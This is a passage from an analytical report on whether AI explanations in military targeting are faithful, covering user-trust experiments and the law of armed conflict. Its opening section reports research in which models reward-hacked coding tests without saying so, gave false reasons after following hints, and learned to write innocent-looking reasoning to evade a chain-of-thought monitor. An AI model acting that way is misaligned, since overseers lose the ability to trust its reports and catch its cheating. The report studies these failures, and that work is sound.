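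The gain was much smaller, about 2 points, when the simulator had to predict answers to related questions without planted cues. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that the warehouse is "not a civilian business". Staff who review a target need to know when the software has ruled out civilian use because someone else said so.

In one training method from Jia and colleagues, only the tokens of the chain of thought directly shape how rewards update the model's parameters, which makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut from prompt to answer. They tested it on programming tasks that rewarded the model for passing a set of visible tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to store the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program, and almost never mentioned this in its reasoning. With the new method, it still cheated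 but mentioned the table in its reasoning far more often.

A further experiment used a model that was first trained on mathematics problems without hints and given wrong hints only afterwards. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training. When it did, about 90 per cent of its chains of thought reflected the hint at least implicitly, while the ordinary model's became less open as training went on. The models in these experiments had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems.

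Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in free text. A model with 397 billion parameters became better at recognising that a hint had influenced it, with accuracy rising from 59 to 68 per cent, but a model with 8 billion did not improve. The explanations helped weak simulators predict the models' behaviour, but they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong, and these misled strong simulators. Training improved the style of the explanations more reliably than their accuracy.

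Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that rewarded models for reasoning in which a monitor found nothing suspicious. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to cheat. Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

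### Summaries of intelligence about a target

Links to source reports let an analyst check something different, namely whether the evidence supports the claim. She does not need access to the model for this, only to the reports. Suppose the summary of the warehouse reads as follows:

- "Armed guards patrol the warehouse at night (report 3)." Report 3 describes two men with torches, "possibly armed".
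- "Unmarked lorries unload there after midnight (reports 4 and 7)." Both reports say this, but report 7 is quoting report 4.
- "The building is a weapons store (report 9)." Report 9 is the comment from the previous shift.

Every link leads to a real report on the right subject. The sentence citing the first report claims more than the report does. The second sentence makes one observation look like two. The third link is accurate and the most useful, because it shows that the conclusion rests on an opinion. A program that only checked whether each linked report contained the stated claim would probably catch the first problem and miss the other two.

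According to Report 8, which the summary omits, a bakery rents the warehouse and takes flour deliveries at night. The summary doesn't link to that report, so an analyst could check every sentence and never learn of the bakery. If the model had the report and left it out, an analyst who read all nine reports would find the omission. If the search program never retrieved the report, the model could not have used it, so even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would not mention it. To find this fault, the analyst needs to see which reports the search covered and which it passed to the model.

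The evidence a summary cites may also support its conclusion without having caused the model to reach it. If the summary had cited reports 3 and 4, and both supported its conclusion, the comment could still have determined the answer. The analyst could test this by running the model several times with and without the comment, because its answers vary. If the model answers "weapons store" in 27 of 30 attempts with the comment and 9 of 30 without it, the comment accounts for most of those 27 answers. Removing reports 3 and 4 in the same way would show how much they contributed.

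In most of the experiments, the planted hints pointed to wrong answers, and a good model should have ignored them. The previous shift's comment, by contrast, may be right and may draw on information that is not in the other reports. The model can therefore reasonably use the comment, but the analyst needs to know that the model used it.

None of these studies tested a fielded targeting system, such as Maven, through which American forces have used Claude. Most used exam questions with a few fixed answers and a single short cue. Intelligence files are longer, contain many overlapping cues, and often have no answer that can be checked at the time. The studies' mention rates therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a target summary would disclose the cues that influenced it. But the same failure is possible in targeting, since a model can follow an earlier assessment in its prompt and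 write a convincing explanation that gives other reasons.

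## How explanations affect military users' judgement

An explanation that misstates what produced a model's output does harm only if someone acts on it. People may accept a machine's advice more readily than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or less readily (algorithm aversion). Explanations could make either mistake more or less common. For example, a convincing but false explanation may persuade a doubtful analyst to accept a wrong label, while a true one may stop her from rejecting a correct label.

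Either mistake can kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Legal scholars have worried more about automation bias. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the common assumption that decision-support systems augment human decisions without influencing them.

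### Two experiments with Israeli military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) examined this question in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in targeting, and participants used the replica to judge possible strikes. Some were told that the intelligence came from the software, others that it came from human intelligence officers. The scenarios also differed in collateral damage, the harm to civilians expected from the strike.

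Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Their University of Haifa project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggested that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because they worry about AI's limitations and about who is responsible for its errors.

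The second expectation proved right. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when collateral damage was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. When they gave participants more detailed information, the gap between human and AI recommendations disappeared. According to the study's abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features caused this change and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations.

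The features were probably simple. Citing the paper's figures, a reader commented on Schneier's post that the second experiment showed participants three points of source data with each strike scenario. A blog comment is weak evidence, but it fits Shereshevsky's phrase "more detailed information". If the reader is right, participants learned what evidence supported the recommendation, but not how the software had weighed it. For the invented vehicle, such a screen might display "near depot, in convoy, hot engine" without showing that heat has no effect on whether the vehicle goes on the list.

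The gap could also have closed in more than one way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of participants approved strikes recommended by human officers and 45 per cent approved those recommended by the software. Extra detail might raise approval of the software's recommendations to 60 per cent by making the software more persuasive. Or it might lower approval of the officers' recommendations to 45 per cent, because participants who could see the evidence became more critical of the officers too. The abstract's statement that explanations reduced algorithm aversion suggests the first, but more thoughtful evaluation could produce either result.

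Comparing software with human officers shows which source people prefer, but the definitions of automation bias and algorithm aversion depend on how accurate the advice is. If participants had approved 90 per cent of the strikes recommended by each source, the comparison would have shown no preference, although they might have been accepting far too much advice from both. Approving the software's recommendations less often is a mistake only if they are as reliable as the officers'. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

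### Higher approval and better judgement

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions recommendations known to be wrong or explanations known to be deliberately false. The reported results therefore support the claim that explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice, but do not establish that they were right to accept it.

In an invented example, an analyst uses one of three displays to review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

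| Display | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| Explanation that convinces her whether or not the recommendation is right | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| Explanation that helps her check the recommendation | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |

One way to measure her judgement is to subtract one approval rate from the other:

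discrimination = share of right recommendations approved − share of wrong recommendations approved

Without an explanation, her discrimination is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. With the convincing explanation, it is still 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. She approves 20 more strikes, four of them wrong, but is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. With the third display, discrimination rises to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a study recorded only approvals, the convincing explanation would rank highest.

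To measure the effect of faithfulness, researchers would also have to vary the explanations. Participants would see what had really driven the output for some of the right and some of the wrong recommendations, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the others. When the lorry is mistaken for a rocket launcher, for example, the faithful explanation (the earth wall) should lower the approval rate, but a study that treated acceptance as success would count that as a failure.

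Hood (2023), in a monograph from the National Intelligence University in the United States, measured the accuracy of participants working with an AI agent that recommended settings for a user interface. Experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when the recommendations were more explainable, but self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-rated non-experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations that were presented differently each time, and a survey after the experiment suggested that they did so consciously.

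The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but choosing interface settings has little in common with choosing targets. A change in presentation was enough to change how much advice non-experts accepted, which is a warning for anyone designing a targeting screen.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point on a task with known right answers. The cadets used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to identify aircraft as belonging to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet had ten timed rounds with a limit of either 7 or 10 seconds and some of the features partly or fully hidden.

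In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change the answer. The screen attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested. The recommendation was either right or wrong. Combining these three factors produced eight conditions, and in a ninth the cadet received no recommendation.

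None of the conditions included an explanation of why the AI had identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The experiment can therefore show how often people accept wrong advice, and whether a general assurance about the source changes this, but not how explanations affect a user's judgement.

For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn. All 702 had attended university and were no older than 25, like most of the cadets. Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia, also without explaining the AI's advice. They expected aversion to be strongest among people who knew least about AI, to give way to automation bias among those who knew a little, and to level off among those who knew a lot. Their results for automation bias roughly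 followed this pattern.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. A second analysis covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The predicted rates of following the advice were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. In both analyses, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

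Algorithm aversion appeared to be far more common. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. But their count of 516 rounds for the cadets seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, only slightly more than the number counted. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept her answer may therefore have been recorded as rejecting correct advice.

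The number of supposed rejections also suggests that the count includes cadets who agreed with the AI. The advice was right in about half of the 516 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It is more likely that many of them had already given the right answer, since they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but if it also counts agreement as rejection, the problem is larger than they acknowledge. The result for automation bias is more reliable, because it counts only participants who changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

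Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the source had been tested extensively, and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. It hardly mattered to them whether the source was an AI or a human analyst. Both the testing claim and the type of source had little effect on the public.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, since a tested system normally deserves more confidence than an untested one. In the experiment, however, the assurance of testing made cadets more likely to change their answers even though advice from the "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as the other advice. An unfaithful explanation could similarly sway people whose experience elsewhere has given them good reason to take explanations seriously.

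The comparison between cadets and the public also has weaknesses. The cadets were volunteers from one compulsory course, and 44.6 per cent of those invited completed the survey. They answered three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar, and they were better at the task from the start (the public scored 52 per cent in practice). West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decision-making under pressure, which may have helped, but the experiment did not test the effect of that training.

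The study also covered only one form of automation bias, following a wrong recommendation. It did not cover failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst doesn't check whether a warehouse contains a bakery because nothing on the screen mentions one. And the cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's recommendation, whereas a system that nominates targets shows its recommendation first.

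### DARPA's programme and experiments with civilians

Well before these experiments, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had studied how explanations affect users. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to produce models that were easier to explain without becoming much less accurate, and explanations that would help people understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage those models. Part of the motivation was that intelligence analysts receive recommendations from software and must decide which to pursue. Teams at universities and companies developed explanation methods and tested them on users.

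David Gunning and colleagues reported in a 2021 retrospective on the programme that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave them. This finding is about satisfaction and could also hold for unfaithful explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong, which is more promising for targeting.

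Some other experiments have not found that benefit. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. The assistant was about as accurate as the participants, and together they did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results further, but it made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong, as in the second row of the invented table.

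A possible reason is that explanations don't always make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 using mazes for which an AI suggested an exit. They varied the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made the AI's suggestion easier to check. For example, a line drawn through a difficult maze lets someone confirm the exit much faster than they could by solving the maze.

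By this reasoning, an explanation for a man's rating would be more useful if it read "depends mainly on calls from this phone, last confirmed in his possession in March" than if it gave the phone a Shapley value of 0.4. From the first version, the analyst learns what to check and how old the information is. She still needs access to the phone records and enough time to check them, and if the explanation is unfaithful, she will spend that time on the wrong fact.

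Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to do this: having people decide first, making them wait for the AI's suggestion, and showing it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An army that chose targeting software based on users' ratings could therefore pick the version that leads to more mistakes.

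A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly concludes that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. It also finds that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Both a one-word reason and a chart of thirty Shapley values could have this effect.

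### Reluctance in experiments and rapid approval in Gaza

The reluctance that Shereshevsky and his colleagues measured seems hard to reconcile with +972 Magazine's report of an officer who approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. The Israeli military disputes such accounts, and in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, it again insists that trained people make the decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the competing versions at least partly compatible because in both, software examines the data first. They differ on how much analysis and vetting follow. But even if the reports of rapid approval are accurate, the same soldiers might approve targets quickly in war and hesitate in an experiment for several reasons.

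Orders are one reason an officer could approve Lavender's targets even if he distrusted the system. According to +972, his superiors had already decided how far to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias. If an army's procedures require more trust than a system's accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from its leaders' decisions rather than from the operator's bias, and an explanation on the operator's screen would do little to prevent them.

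People also need to know that advice came from AI before they can discount it for that reason. Participants in the Israeli experiments were told the source. In Gaza, according to NZ Herald, reports delivered to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived, including whether it came from human analysts. Even a commander with strong algorithm aversion would have had no reason to apply it to such a report.

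Even if people remain reluctant to approve targets chosen by software, the volume of targets can lead to many more strikes. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with software that could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders approved 80 per cent of the human targets but only 40 per cent of the software's, they would approve 80 strikes a year in the first case and 7,300 in the second, about 90 times as many. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, blames both the speed of target generation and the way it made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Shereshevsky leaves open whether, in a war with such deep enmity, armies without the software would have struck as many targets as human staff could find.

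Time pressure limits what an explanation can do. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) imagines a commander with aircraft that have minutes of fuel left and a screen on which the AI has highlighted one building. He can still refuse, but the highlighting has already drawn his attention to that option. The West Point cadets had only seconds, but comparing three visible features is much quicker than checking who was carrying a phone.

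Soldiers who use a system every day may become less watchful than people who see it once in a survey. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If Israeli officers knew of the early check that found Lavender right in 90 per cent of cases, they may have watched less closely for the 10 per cent it got wrong. After seeing a hundred explanations that looked reasonable, a soldier might pay little attention to the next one.

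Anger could also have had an effect. The reader who summarised *Black Box Warfare* under Schneier's post also wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Approval was also higher among men and political conservatives. The officers' accounts concern the first weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023, when vengeful feelings were presumably strong. A person who wants to approve a strike may use an explanation as a justification and stop looking for faults in it.

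Another reader of the blog asked whether the personnel had behaved differently because researchers were studying them. They may have taken more care over civilian deaths than they would under routine conditions, or less, since nobody would die if they made a mistake. The experiment cannot show which effect was stronger, but being observed could explain the gap between decisions about human and AI recommendations only if it affected the two differently.

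Military exercises could test some of these possible causes. Officers could use the same replica with and without a daily quota and a time limit. Some of the recommendations would be deliberately wrong, and some of the reasons deliberately false. If officers approved more wrong targets only under the quota or time limit, the working conditions would be at fault. If they approved more whenever they saw a false reason, the explanations would be misleading them.

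## What the law of armed conflict requires a commander to understand

An officer may approve a target within seconds because of a heavy workload, but he is still bound by the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what soldiers may attack. Its rules on attack are older than the software that now recommends targets, and none of them mentions explanations. However, they depend on whoever plans or approves an attack knowing certain facts.

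The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in force since December 1978. In *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counted 169 states bound by the treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but states generally accept that its core rules on attack are also customary law, which binds everyone. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duty to verify a target was already law before the Protocol, although the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls that duty new.

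### The three rules of attack

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The commander therefore has to know what each target is at the time of the attack. An explanation can help by naming a feature he can check, such as tubes on a lorry, but only if the feature bears on the target's legal status.

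Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that AI has more promise for distinction than for the other two rules, because it can find patterns in vast amounts of data. His first doubt concerns civilians who lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. An American naval handbook does not define direct participation and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. A score based on a man's contacts and phone changes is weak evidence of what he is doing now, and a faithful explanation of the score would show this.

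Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander needs to estimate who is nearby, what the weapon will do to them and what the attack would gain. An explanation of why a model classified a warehouse as a weapons store contains none of these estimates. Another model may estimate the casualties, but Sullivan doubts that software can fully assess military advantage, which changes with the course of the war. He cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of it are possible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the protection of civilians may gradually weaken if armies substitute probabilities for the qualitative judgements that the law requires.

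Article 57 of the Protocol, which covers precautions, requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify that the objectives to be attacked" are military, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give warning if circumstances permit. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

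Some of these duties require a commander to know the alternatives. Knowing why a warehouse ranks first on a list is not enough to judge whether striking another storage site would achieve the same with fewer people nearby. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that armies must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, a commander must look for a safer way to attack even when the casualty estimate is low.

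The duty to verify targets comes closest to requiring a reason for a nomination. Quéguiner describes it as a duty to make the effort, so an attacker can fulfil it and still be wrong. An army must use the most effective means reasonably available, though it does not have to own the most advanced sensors. A commander in doubt must get more information before attacking, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. Quéguiner criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 that relied on tracing satellite phones, because locating a phone does not establish who is carrying it. Lavender's phone-based ratings reportedly had the same weakness.

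### The reasonable commander

Because the law tolerates honest errors, courts need a standard for judging them. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied one in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general for the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" who made reasonable use of the available information could have expected. They applied a similar test to distinction, holding that nobody may attack a person if it is unreasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant.

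Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could have known beforehand. In one case, judges found a shelling disproportionate even though half of the victims were soldiers, because excessive civilian harm was clearly foreseeable when the attackers planned the attack.

The standard is well established, but how it applies to a model's output is unsettled. The available information probably includes more than the sentence on the commander's screen. If he had an hour to decide and did not open underlying intelligence that he could have reached in a minute, a court might find that he failed to make reasonable use of it. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to support their legal judgements, and that there is a limit to how far they may rely on them. Where that limit lies is still disputed.

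### Whether verification requires an explanation

Sullivan goes further and regards explainability as embedded in the rules of attack. His argument about precautions comes down to four steps:

1. An attacker must verify that the target is a military objective.
2. He cannot verify this without knowing the basis of the recommendation.
3. An opaque model hides that basis.
4. The rules of attack therefore require explainable models.

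The law on the first step is settled, although what is feasible depends on the time available. When a target appears suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria chosen in advance, as long as it still allows practical precautions.

The second step is the weakest. Commanders have always verified tips without knowing their basis. If an anonymous caller reports a rocket launcher in a barn and a drone then films it there, the commander has verified the target without finding out how the caller knew. As Quéguiner notes, commanders nearly always depend on indirect information from intelligence services, and the law does not expect them to have firsthand knowledge of the target.

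Drone footage cannot show that a man belongs to an armed group. If an AI system's recommendation is the only evidence that he does, the commander must know what it is based on to tell a reasonable belief from a suspicion. Sullivan uses "basis" to mean both the information behind a recommendation and how the system weighed it. A commander who can read the underlying reports can judge them himself, whatever weight the system gave each one. When there is too much to read, such as years of phone records, he needs to know the weighting because he is relying on the system's judgement instead of his own.

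The third step is true of the weighting but not necessarily of the inputs, which the software can display. Sullivan points out that a neural network may perform millions of operations, so unlike human reasoning that tracing them would not make the result understandable. But an analyst can often find out what an output depends on without tracing them, for example by removing one phone's data and running the model again.

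Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would be too strong, because they would show only that a commander may not rely on an unexplained recommendation alone. He could still look for other evidence or decide not to attack. A model with unfaithful explanations might also count as explainable without revealing the basis for its recommendations.

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, conclude more guardedly that the law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that using a fully opaque system could violate it because the system's behaviour would be too hard to foresee and explain. They write mainly about physical weapons, not decision-support software. Both positions are scholarly opinion. Article 57 contains a duty to verify targets but no duty to explain models.

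### Familiarity in place of explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations help soldiers much. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals typical of radar stations, and the soldier who fires it needs to know when it will do so reliably, not why. Wood accepts that explanations of opaque models help engineers design the models and look for faults. In combat, however, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. He also borrows an example in which the heat map explaining why a picture might show a husky looks very similar to the one explaining why the same picture might show a flute.

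Wood thinks soldiers need familiarity with the system. He compares opaque AI to a military dog, whose handler cannot read its mind but has worked with it long enough to predict what it will do. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog and doubts that a stranger could do so from a description. He fears that explanations will lead armies to think anyone who can read the screen can operate the system, or to treat explainability as a formality.

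Familiarity depends on feedback, though. A dog's owner soon finds out whether there was food in the grass, but an analyst who approves a strike on a man because of his phone records may never learn whether he was a fighter. Without that feedback, she cannot learn when the software tends to be wrong.

Knowing that a system is usually right about lorries in open country helps a commander decide how far to trust it, but Article 57 also requires him to verify the particular lorry it has selected. An explanation can help him do that if it is faithful and names something he can check. Wood's point about time is strongest for combat systems that need a decision within seconds. Analysts who build up a case against a target over several days have time to read an explanation.

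Wood's final example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner. He blames this partly on overconfidence in the ship's combat system, but according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew trusted the system too little. On either account, a description of the system's internal workings would probably not have saved the airliner.

### The limits of human explanations

In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) disputes the assumption, often made by people who object to opaque software, that a human decision-maker could have given the real reasons. In one experiment she describes, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They explained that they liked the box or that their mother used it. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter secretly gave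 them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained why they had chosen the woman they had in fact rejected.

Kovite, a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, sees similar failures in American strikes in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day of the previous week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men building a fighting position, one of them armed, and called in an air strike. In Kunduz in 2015, an aircrew member asked whether the people outside a building, which was a Doctors Without Borders hospital, might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. Kovite hopes that AI that can explain itself would make such errors easier to find and correct.

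Later experiments with language models weaken that hope. A model that follows a professor's hint and then writes a different argument for its answer is behaving much like the people who named Tide. But an engineer can delete the hint and run the model again, whereas nobody can repeat the Kunduz decision with one thing changed. This advantage of software over people supports part of Kovite's case.

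Her comparison is less important in law than it first appears, because the reasonable commander test does not require an officer to know what went on in his own brain. Judges can ask whether the information he had supported a reasonable belief that the target was lawful. If it did, his belief was reasonable even if he is mistaken about what swayed him. By the same reasoning, a commander who has examined enough evidence himself does not need a faithful explanation of the model that flagged the target, but one who adopts the model's conclusion without examining the evidence does.

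### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

None of these arguments covers the legal consequences of a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Suppose the embankment produced the label on the lorry with the irrigation pipes, but the screen shows the lorry's "long tubes" as the reason. A commander approves a strike because of that explanation, and the strike kills the driver. As far as is publicly known, no international court has judged such a case. The analysis below applies established rules to new facts, and lawyers could disagree with it.

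The commander relied on the explanation honestly, and it probably makes his belief look reasonable too. If the screen had shown "earth wall around the vehicle", a reasonable officer would have been in doubt and had to seek more information. The lorry, the model and the picture are the same in both cases, but the unfaithful explanation removed the doubt that should have led to another check.

The result may be different if the army's own tests had shown that the explanation tool often named the wrong features. A reasonably well-informed commander would then have given the tool's explanations little weight. If the army had kept those test results from him, he might be blameless even though the state had failed to do everything feasible. Quéguiner stresses that a breach of the duty to take precautions entails international responsibility.

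He also holds the intelligence services responsible for unreliable information, and commanders responsible for wrong decisions they make through incompetence, negligence or bad faith when the intelligence was reliable. An explanation tool adds a step to this chain of decisions, and it is not obvious who is responsible for it. A contractor may have written the tool, a testing office may have approved it, and a staff officer may have chosen to display it. Blanchard and Bruun call a similar difficulty with autonomous weapons the "many hands problem".

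A mistake of fact can protect a commander from conviction if it means he lacked the intent the crime requires. The Case Matrix Network lists the intention to make civilians the object of the attack as an element of the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who believed he was destroying a rocket launcher had no such intention. In the Galić case, the ICTY held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes recklessness but not mere negligence. When the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed they were combatants. A convincing explanation of why the AI selected the target would be useful evidence for the defence on that point.

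A convincing but false explanation would help the commander less if he had already seen the tool give persuasive reasons for several wrong labels and had kept approving strikes without checking, because that begins to look like recklessness. Without that history, an army might get better legal protection from a convincing explanation than from a faithful one, because a faithful explanation would sometimes have warned the commander of a mistake, and a prosecutor could later use that warning against him.

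Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The ICTY prosecutor argued it as an alternative to the charge that Galić had ordered the campaign against Sarajevo, but the judges convicted him for his own part in the crimes. The doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software cannot be one. If an AI system's explanation misled the officer who approved a strike, there may be no guilty subordinate.

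A superior must also have known of the crimes or had reason to know. If he reviews a hundred strike files and each contains a sensible reason, he has little cause for suspicion. He might still be liable in his own right if he ordered his staff to use a tool he knew was misleading. But the same false explanation makes conviction harder at each level of command.

The duty to cancel an attack depends on what "becomes apparent". Suppose a man's rating depends mainly on data from his phone, but the explanation on the analyst's screen lists three visits to a military base. On the morning of the strike, an intercepted call shows that his brother now carries the phone. The analyst sees no connection between the call and the listed visits, so she does not raise it, and the strike goes ahead. A faithful explanation would have listed the phone data, which would have made the call an obvious reason to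 stop.

It is hard to say whether anyone broke the law in this case. The army had the information, but its importance was not apparent to the people who could have cancelled the attack. Quéguiner notes that attackers must update their information if time passes between planning and attack. The army may have done so but checked the wrong facts.

An unfaithful explanation can also lead to the right decision by accident. An officer who looks closely at the lorry's tubes may recognise them as irrigation pipes and call off the strike, although the embankment that produced the label is still there.

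### Autonomous weapons and knowledge before activation

With a decision-support system, a commander can ask for more information about each target before he approves it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that users of an autonomous weapon make their legal assessments before they activate it, and that those assessments must remain valid throughout the attack. The commander has to know what kinds of object the weapon will attack, how it behaves where he is sending it, and how many civilians are likely to be there. If the surroundings change quickly or the weapon operates for a long time, his knowledge may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

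At that point, there is no individual attack to explain. Engineers could try to list the possible reasons for an attack in advance, but Wood objects that they cannot know exactly what the weapon will meet, or from what angle and in what light, so their list would be either too long to use or incomplete. He concludes that explanations have no value during an unsupervised weapon's mission.

Explanations could inform the decision to activate an autonomous weapon. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests that operators test a weapon in simulations and examine which signals it recognised and prioritised. Whoever decided to give the weapon the task after seeing these explanations could then be responsible for a later error. This fits the Pentagon's position that the law of armed conflict imposes duties on people, not weapons.

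A misleading explanation at this stage could do more damage than one on a commander's screen. If the weapon's explanation for every launcher it finds is "long tubes", testers may approve it for use in farmland. It could then attack one lorry after another behind farm embankments, with nobody looking at the pictures first. Salmanowitz also raises the possibility of a weapon that attacks a target only if its explanation meets certain criteria. The pipe lorry would pass that check, because long tubes on a flatbed are a good reason to suspect a rocket launcher.

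The duty to cancel an attack is also harder to fulfil. If nobody supervises the weapon, the commander has to set limits beforehand on how long it operates, where, and against what types of target. He can choose these limits sensibly only if he knows what the weapon actually responds to.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. According to Blanchard and Bruun, this requirement clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is less clear how far it covers software that only informs a decision. The ICRC argues that the review should include decision-support systems that are built into weapon platforms or influence how armies use weapons. Until states settle this, an army could put a program like Lavender into service without a legal review of the program or of the reasons it displays.

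## Explainability rules for military AI

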